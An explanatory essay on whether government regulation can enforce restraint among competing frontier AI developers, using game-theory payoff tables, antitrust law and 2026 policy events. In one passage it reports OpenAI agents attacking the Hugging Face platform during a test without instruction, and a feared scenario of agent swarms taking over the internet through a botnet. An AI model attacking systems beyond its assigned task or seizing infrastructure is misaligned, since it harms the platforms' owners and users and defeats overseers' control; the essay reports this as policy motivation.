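# Government regulation as the enforcer of restraint among AI developers, and its dependence on rival states

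## What problem would government enforcement solve?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a handful, most of them American, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. In 2026 the heads of several said publicly that the whole field should slow down so that safety work could keep up, but their companies kept releasing stronger models. The usual explanation is that a company that slows down alone loses its place to one that doesn't, and that the companies have no good way to hold one another to a common slowdown.

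A government can order all the AI companies on its territory to hold back, inspect them, and punish any that cheat. That is the basic case for regulation as an enforcer of restraint, where restraint means giving up speed or capability for safety. But frontier developers work under more than one government, and no one can enforce restraint on governments in the same way.

### Two developers, four outcomes

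Suppose two developers, A and B, are about equally strong. Each chooses between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The scores below cover everything a developer cares about, from revenue to the chance that AI goes badly wrong, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

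The numbers are arbitrary, and for now only their order matters. If both race, neither gains much commercial advantage over the other and everyone lives with more danger, so each prefers both restraining (3) to both racing (1). But A does best if it races while B holds back, because A then takes the market and the lead.

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat.

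A has two separate reasons to race here. One is temptation, since racing gets A 5 instead of 3 if B holds back. The other is fear, since holding back gets A 0 instead of 1 if B races. A developer with no wish to get ahead would still race out of fear, and one certain that its rival will hold back would still race out of temptation. Inspectors who confirm that B has slowed down would therefore remove A's fear but not its temptation, because their report also confirms that A can gain by racing.

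Suppose a lone racer gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because an AI system that escapes control would hurt its own maker as much as anyone. Temptation disappears, because racing alone is now worse than the 3 each developer gets from mutual restraint, but fear stays. Each developer would then restrain itself as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and good inspections might be enough. It's hard to tell how close real developers are to this milder case. Axios reported that staff of several American laboratories who signed a petition for a slowdown in July 2026 blamed "intense competitive pressure", which sounds more like fear. But a company moved mainly by temptation would have good reason to call its motive fear, so public statements are weak evidence.

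### Promises and the power to compel

If A and B promised each other to restrain, the promise by itself would not change the payoffs in the table. A would still get 5 rather than 3 by cheating if B kept the promise, and would still avoid the 0 by cheating if B broke it.

An agreement lasts only if the parties would do worse by breaking it than by keeping it. In a self-enforcing agreement, this is true without an outsider's help, for instance because the other party would retaliate or refuse to cooperate again. Two drivers who keep to the same side of the road have such an agreement, since neither gains by swerving. An externally enforced agreement depends on an external enforcer, an outside party that can detect and punish breaches. A lease is an example, because a court can enforce it against either the landlord or the tenant.

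The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for external enforcement in *Leviathan* (1651). When one party to a bargain has to perform first, he wrote, that party has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed without fear of some coercive power. His solution was a common power strong enough to compel both parties. Even a perfectly honest party would be unwise to go first without such a power. The threat of punishment removes the second party's temptation to break the bargain and, because the first party knows about the penalty, much of the first party's fear.

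In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, took a position close to Hobbes's when he called for legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The US government had already shown that it could restrict frontier models. Earlier that year, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

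However, the table would also fit two shops that both want high prices but are each tempted to undercut the other, and governments normally want shops to compete. The fact that A and B would both gain from mutual restraint therefore doesn't show that a government should help them achieve it. That depends on how restraint affects everyone else, who gain if it prevents disasters and lose if it merely protects the leading companies.

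Smaller companies suspect the second. In New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto developer Cohere, objects that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, similarly called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models can't. These are serious objections to particular rules, and a badly designed rule could easily have these effects. There is still a case for an enforcer if racing is dangerous to the public, but most of that case disappears if it isn't, whatever the developers prefer.

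### Firms under governments, governments under no one

Hobbes recognized that his solution works only within a state, because sovereigns have no common power over them. He compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, though he thought this more bearable than the same condition among individuals, since each sovereign protects the work of its own subjects. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can compel them, not that relations between them are chaotic. States sign treaties and often keep them, but a treaty between great powers such as the United States and China has to be self-enforcing, because no court can force them to comply.

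The race has two layers. Within a country, firms compete under one government that can act as an external enforcer. Governments also compete with each other, and the same table applies with the United States and China in place of A and B.

Amodei's own plan divides along roughly this line. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each developer admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress (some of which "will require government support"), and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Fear and temptation also appear among states. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's fear that Chinese projects could move ahead if US companies slowed by more than their lead, and his view that a broad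 agreement to limit the overall rate of AI development would create an enormous temptation to defect.

The layers also interact. Suppose the US government orders A and B to restrain and both obey. Their domestic payoffs seem to rise from 1 each to 3 each. But the order also means that the United States chooses "restrain" in the table where China is the other player, and if China races, the United States is the only one restraining. That domestic payoff of 3 is based on the assumption that A and B are the only developers in the world. If a foreign developer is racing, they may get less than 3, and how much less is mostly an empirical question about how quickly that developer could catch up.

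The main American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Meta, and Microsoft. Their closest foreign rivals are Chinese, including DeepSeek and the developers of the GLM and Kimi models. Others are some way behind. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told New England Public Media that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

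The rules of the United States and China matter most because of where these companies are. The United States alone has 74 per cent of the world's computing capacity, according to a White House report that Kumari cites via Fortune. The European Union and the United Kingdom have few frontier developers but can set conditions for models that companies offer in their markets. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* describes the EU's AI-specific law as the most comprehensive in the world. Britain has so far relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, and Anthropic declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release.

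### How much restraint?

The table offers two choices, but actual proposals range from a few extra weeks of testing to a permanent ban. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reasonably objects that "pacing the frontier" can mean almost anything without a timeline.

Testing before release is the least demanding form of restraint. A developer holds back a finished model while its own staff or outsiders check it for dangerous behaviour. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company while the release is delayed.

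Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. A government could, for example, limit the computing power used in AI development, limit the use of AI to automate AI research, or impose waiting periods. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, because he worries about AI systems improving themselves faster than people can follow.

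Other proposals would restrict AI according to its capability. Amodei would have the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed, goes further in one respect by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. A full pause would be stricter still. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders goes beyond a pause and would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Casar defends the bill in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

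These differences affect whether there is a dilemma, because the table requires that both developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Several chief executives say they do when restraint means testing and moderate pacing. Amodei does not say this about a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but also because he expects great benefits and believes that developers can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, presses him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, a government that imposed one would be overruling him rather than helping developers keep a bargain they want.

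Degrees of restraint also explain why developers sometimes slow down alone, which the table taken literally rules out. In November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading, after a slide the week before, is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but it does suggest that a small delay leaves a developer much better off than the 0 in the table, though a year's delay probably would not.

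### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026 most of this was theory. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. In September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and on November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits again. Governments hesitated. The White House obtained a voluntary accord, President Trump maintained that the United States must not lose its lead over China, and the European Commission's president offered the laboratories talks. VandeHei and Allen wrote that by early December there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", although Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made legislation more likely.

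People who favour a slowdown disagree about how much one government could achieve. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the July petitioners hold that no company or country can slow things down alone. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain so much from following American ones that the United States could regulate alone and probably stay ahead. If a state binds all its developers, does their restraint depend entirely on what rival states do?

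## Why can AI developers not hold one another to an agreement?

In theory, developers could sometimes hold one another to an agreement. The table in the previous section describes a single choice, but real developers release new models every few months and can respond to what a rival did last time. Companies that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain an agreement that no court enforces, because a company that cheats loses the other's future cooperation.

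### When retaliation is enough

Suppose A and B play the same game repeatedly, with each round lasting about as long as it takes to build one generation of models. Each follows a policy of restraining until the other races, then racing in every later round.

If A cheats, it gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2. B then races from the next round on, A's best reply is to race as well, and A gets 1 per round where it would have had 3. So cheating brings 2 now and costs 2 in every later round. Let w be the weight A puts on the next round, so that a point next round is worth w points today, a point in the round after that is worth w², and so on. The later losses add up to 2w + 2w² + 2w³ + …, which equals 2w/(1 − w). Cheating doesn't pay if that sum is at least 2, which is true when

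w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what A gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the cheater's payoff (5) minus the punishment payoff (1).

The weight w combines A's patience with the chance that there will be another round worth playing. Even a perfectly patient company has a w of only 0.4 if it believes each round has a 60 per cent chance of settling the race for good. Its later losses from cheating then come to 1.33, less than the 2 it gains, so it cheats. This matters for AI because some developers think the race could soon be decided. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. If one company could gain a permanent lead this way, w would fall just when restraint was most valuable. Someone who expects decades of ordinary competition should put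 w well above 0.5, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

Slow detection also raises the required weight. If B needs two rounds to find out that A has cheated, A collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the required weight becomes about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). If B needs four rounds, it is about 0.84. B can see a public release on the day it happens, but a larger training run inside A's data centres might stay secret for months. A private agreement on release dates should therefore be easier to police than one on how fast capabilities grow inside the companies.

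The calculation also assumes that B's retaliation reduces A's payoff to 1 per round. If A keeps a lead from cheating and still gets 2 per round after B retaliates, the required weight is 0.67. If A still gets 3 or more, no amount of patience is enough.

An agreement is harder to sustain among more developers, partly because there are more chances for someone to cheat. If A thinks that each of five rivals is 90 per cent likely to keep the agreement, and that their decisions are independent, it should put the chance that all five keep it at only 59 per cent. Retaliation is also harder to target. If B punishes A by racing, it also harms the developers that kept their word, so B may overlook a small breach rather than bring the whole agreement down. A developer that expects this has less to fear from committing one.

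Finally, patience makes restraint possible without making it likely. Even if w is 0.9, A's best choice is still to race if A expects B to race forever. Companies that are already racing need a way to change course together, and in practice that requires them to talk.

### How people play a race

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in races of this kind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, matched them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The round also paid each player according to both choices:

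| Your choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or 50 if the two were tied. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

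Within a round, Unsafe always yields more than Safe, even when both players choose it, so the table alone doesn't create the dilemma described in the previous section, though the whole race can. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 units. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 61 at the lowest risk setting, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Even at the highest setting, a player is still tempted to choose Unsafe, because doing so just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, which is worth about 99 units.

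The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People did not play significantly safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The state of the race did predict them. In an analysis of 338 participants, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had last played Safe, the estimate implies that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players in front, but this result is more fragile, since it is statistically significant in only one of the two full models.

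This looks more like fear than greed, and it fits the idea that people restrain themselves as long as others do. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn that the associations don't isolate cause and effect. Their participants also couldn't make binding commitments, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agreement would have held.

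*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) put seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, humans had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Among the models, the rate was lowest for GPT-5-nano, at 17 per cent, and highest for three Gemini models, at 73 to 83 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both humans and Claude Sonnet 5, but it had almost no predictive value for GPT-5-nano.

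These figures are not good evidence of how cautious each model is, let alone the company that made it, because a sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks moved the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. They also ran races with three to five players and found no steady rise or fall in Unsafe play as the group grew. Payoffs and prompts changed along with group size, so these races don't settle whether extra competitors make restraint harder, and the arithmetic above is still the better guide to that question.

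### Why the law won't enforce a pact

A and B could try to strengthen a weak bargain by signing a contract that lets a court award damages for breach. In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally won't enforce a contract to do something the Act forbids, so A couldn't sue B for racing. However, customers who lost money because of the agreement could sue both companies for three times their losses, and the government could prosecute.

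Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional code that barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court refused to weigh this argument, holding that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad" and that anyone who wanted an exception for dangerous products should ask Congress. An AI developer that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that competition had become too dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

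An agreement can break antitrust law even if it doesn't concern prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete on pollution controls and had delayed fitting the devices to cars. The companies settled that year without a trial or an admission of guilt, so no judge ruled on the charge. The government's theory was that competitors may not jointly decide how fast to innovate. On its face, that theory also covers AI developers who want to delay a technology that they say could harm the public, even though the carmakers allegedly delayed one that protected it.

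The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly concludes that a court could treat a currently proposed pacing agreement as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing safe harbours, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, protect the companies only partly.

Some cooperation on safety is still legal. Each company is free to slow down on its own, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes exchanging technical warnings from agreeing on strategy. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share information on cyberattacks, since details of a threat reveal little about prices or plans. Warnings about a flaw in a model are similar. A pacing agreement, however, would have to cover release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation, which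 are much closer to what antitrust law protects.

Legal risk can discourage AI developers even from cooperation that a court would allow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes this point about projects ranging from testing each other's models to pausing jointly when a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on permissible safety coordination as early as 2024.

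### Promises with an exit

Joint promises are legally risky, so developers have mostly made separate ones. A company that sets its own policy avoids the antitrust problem because it isn't agreeing with anyone, but it also remains free to change that policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Frontier developers are rarely far apart, so this exception could easily cover most of the situations in which a pause would be expensive.

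In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may have changed since.

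Such clauses make restraint conditional, as A and B do in the repeated game. A company that promised to restrain itself whatever its rivals did would give up its only means of retaliation. But these clauses give rivals little assurance, because each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met, and a single defector can release every developer if they all reserve the right to match the least careful one.

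Some recent commitments are more encouraging. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed, without waiting for other developers. OpenAI pledged to do the same. But these promises are new, and so far they burden the companies much less than falling behind would. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that they would survive a real conflict with a company's interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill could end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Karpf may be too pessimistic about what inspectors can achieve by publishing bad news, but even a fully independent evaluator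 can only report a breach, and someone else has to penalize the developer.

### From a letter to a request for relief

The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 seem to have concluded that AI developers cannot hold one another to an agreement. Their companies could in principle have negotiated with one another, but the employees asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

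Amodei adopted their phrase two months later. He cited the speed of progress and an incident that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that slowing down by even a year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

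The first step of Amodei's plan is embedded evaluators. A developer can take this step on its own, although Amodei wants governments to make the others follow. The second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, faces obstacles under antitrust law.

For the second step, Amodei suggested that government mediate the talks between companies "or at least enable" them, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Officials would not need to take part, but they would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought pacing would work best, though, through "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

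Within a week, on 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They say the law does not allow competitors "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the reasoning in the engineers' case. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

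The companies face a lawsuit over a pact that none of them could enforce. The plaintiffs may fail to prove that there was a binding agreement, since several chief executives publicly endorsing an essay falls short of one.

Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two prominent enforcers from the previous administration, also saw no need for special treatment. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had nevertheless approached Congress and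 federal regulators about an exemption broad enough to permit a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than a waiver for conversations.

Guidance is more likely. The Justice Department was reportedly considering it in September, but neither guidance nor a waiver for pacing appears to have followed by late November. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, most of the antitrust specialists who responded opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. They disagreed about how much guidance could permit. Some thought judges could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, while one said the engineers' case arguably prevents courts and agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety.

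Companies can also request a business review letter, in which the Antitrust Division states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Division reopened that programme in July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given the shareholder advisory firm ISS in 1987. In *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, Lent and Schwartz (2026) say the two decisions show both the value and the limits of such guidance. A letter can't stop customers from suing, although a court may find the agency's view persuasive.

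A waiver that let AI developers talk to one another might ease their fear of each other, but each would still be tempted to cheat.

### Would relief create a cartel?

A full exemption could go further by making the pact a lawful contract that a court might enforce. The government would then be enforcing terms the companies had written for themselves, which is what critics fear.

The American Conservative objects that a joint slowdown would let AI developers spend less without the fear that a hungrier competitor would overtake them. Developers now spend huge sums to keep up with one another, it argues, and OpenAI's losses have grown even as its revenue has risen. The magazine compares this to American railways, which lobbied for published rates partly because publication exposed any cartel member that secretly gave customers discounts. It suggests that Amodei's evaluators would expose cheating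 on a slowdown in the same way.

The railway comparison is uncomfortably close, because any inspection strong enough to hold companies to a safety agreement could also hold them to one that merely protects their profits. Whether an agreement serves safety or profits depends on its terms and on who sets them.

If Congress or a regulator sets the limits, developers A and B don't have to agree with each other on anything. Each obeys the law separately, and neither needs to see the other's release plans or training budget. One of the Chamber's specialists, who rejects an exemption, favours regulation in advance because the major developers have shown that their own incentives don't lead them to protect the public. The Supreme Court similarly told the engineers to take their case to Congress.

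Established developers can still try to shape government rules. US antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would hurt their rivals, as the Supreme Court held in a 1961 case about railways campaigning against truckers. So the cartel objection remains when a government sets the limits. But lawmakers can hear from smaller developers and customers before they vote, exempt companies far from the frontier, and change the limits later without the regulated companies' consent. A private pact offers outsiders none of these protections, and it doesn't bind a developer that refuses to sign.

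## How does a binding rule change what each developer does?

Suppose the government orders A and B to restrain themselves and fines either one for racing. A developer that is thinking of racing will care about the expected penalty, which is the chance that the government detects and punishes a breach, multiplied by the size of the punishment. Call this P and measure it in the same points as the payoffs. It reduces every payoff from racing in the original table:

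| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 − P |
| **A races** | A gets 5 − P, B gets 0 | A gets 1 − P, B gets 1 − P |

### How large the penalty has to be

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 − P by racing, so restraint is better once P exceeds 2. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 − P by racing, so restraint is better once P exceeds 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes A restrain whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B. Neither incurs the penalty, and each gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get if both raced without a penalty.

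Smaller penalties can make developers worse off. If P is 0.5, both still race, and each gets 0.5 instead of 1. If P is 1.5, each developer does better by doing the opposite of the other. When B restrains, A gets 3.5 by racing and 3 by restraining. When B races, A gets −0.5 by racing and 0 by restraining. One developer therefore races and the other restrains, but the table doesn't determine which. The racer gets 3.5 even after its expected fine, while the developer that obeys gets 0, less than the 1 it got with no law. A law-abiding company could reasonably campaign for either a harsher penalty or none.

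The thresholds of 2 and 1 are the sizes of A's temptation and fear. In general, the expected penalty must exceed both for restraint to be the best choice whatever the other developer does.

The fine has to be larger than the expected penalty because some breaches go undetected. If the government catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed 8 points, which is more than the 5 that a lone racer gains. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 20. A company can't pay more than it owns, so raising the fine beyond that amount doesn't increase the real penalty.

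Ordinary regulation is often easier to enforce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an Indian company that would spend 100 million rupees a year to comply with data protection law and would lose 3.5 billion, in fines and reputation, if the authorities punished it for a breach. Because compliance costs so much less than the punishment, the company should comply even if the chance of being punished is only about 3 per cent. A frontier developer that complies may give up its place in the race, and at a 3 per cent chance of punishment the fine in the table would have to be about 67 points to make compliance worthwhile.

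### When expectations decide

Fear may well be stronger than temptation among real developers. Suppose a lone racer gets 4 instead of 5, and a developer that restrains alone gets −1 instead of 0. Temptation is then 1 and fear is 2. With an expected penalty of 1.5, A does better by restraining if B restrains (3 against 2.5) and better by racing if B races (−0.5 against −1), so both mutual restraint and mutual racing are stable.

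What A does then depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If that probability is q, A should restrain when

P > q × temptation + (1 − q) × fear

With a penalty of 1.5, A restrains only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain. With a penalty of 1.9, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. A government can therefore set a smaller penalty if developers have more confidence in each other, but only a penalty above 2 would work without any confidence.

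Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar role for expectations in a richer model with no government. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI and can see each other's capabilities. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this danger is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour), but lasting joint restraint is not. If the danger is high, the firms pace themselves. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium. Faster safety research favours pacing, but in a standard version of the model, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

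A legal penalty, like the danger of disaster, reduces the value of racing. A moderate penalty could plausibly change the position of firms that would certainly have raced, so that they might either race or hold back. To hold back, they would still need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

### Restraint without being undercut

A public law can provide that reason. If A and B face the same known penalty, A can delay a model without assuming that B will use the delay to overtake it. B also knows that A has this protection, and A knows that B knows, which matters when fear is strong. Without the law, if A is willing to hold back but thinks B expects it to race, A should expect B to race in self-defence, and A will then race too. Two developers that don't want to race could still do so because each misjudged what the other believed.

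A published rule with published inspection results is better than a private assurance from the regulator to developer A, because developer B might never hear of the assurance. The published rule also protects a cautious chief executive from investors who would question why the company is holding back, because its competitors have to hold back too.

A binding rule restrains developers only if they believe the government will punish a breach. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, describe regulation as a game in which one side moves first and the other chooses its best response. When the government moves first, the companies respond to the penalty they expect, which may be less than the one in the statute. If officials seem likely to excuse the country's leading developer, that developer expects a smaller penalty, and every rival has to worry about being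 undercut again.

### What rivals know about each other

Inspections could also reveal how far ahead or behind each developer is, which might not make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which this information usually makes a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also varies enmity, which is how much teams dislike each other's success.

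The results below come from the model's formulas, assuming that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and that capabilities range from 0 to 2. A team can therefore gain at most half that range by abandoning safety altogether.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
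| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay in front. More teams usually increase the danger too, except when teams know only their own capabilities. Then the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If enmity is half as strong and capabilities range from 0 to 5, moving from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

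Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If a firm can hide its capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so pacing is harder to sustain. The conclusions probably differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what others do, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond continually. Real developers are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, at least if they can see their rivals' progress before the race is over.

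A binding safety minimum would also reduce the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which a team that knows a rival is close is tempted to cut safety. A team that the law holds to a fixed level of safety can't act on that temptation, so transparency looks safer with an enforcer.

### Punishing the wrong risks

The cases so far assume that the government should want restraint. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study what happens if that assumption is sometimes false. Pairs of developers race over many rounds for one large prize. A developer that takes precautions gives up a small part of its payoff and moves at speed 1. One that skips them moves faster, for example at 1.5, but may suffer a setback and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and the researchers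 calculate which one spreads.

At a speed of 1.5, there are three ranges of risk:

| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

At the 33 per cent boundary, the risk of losing everything exactly cancels the benefit of moving 1.5 times as fast. Skipping precautions still spreads well above that risk because a careless developer takes the whole prize from any careful one it races. Copying a rival's last move doesn't help, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that retaliation fails when one victory settles the race.

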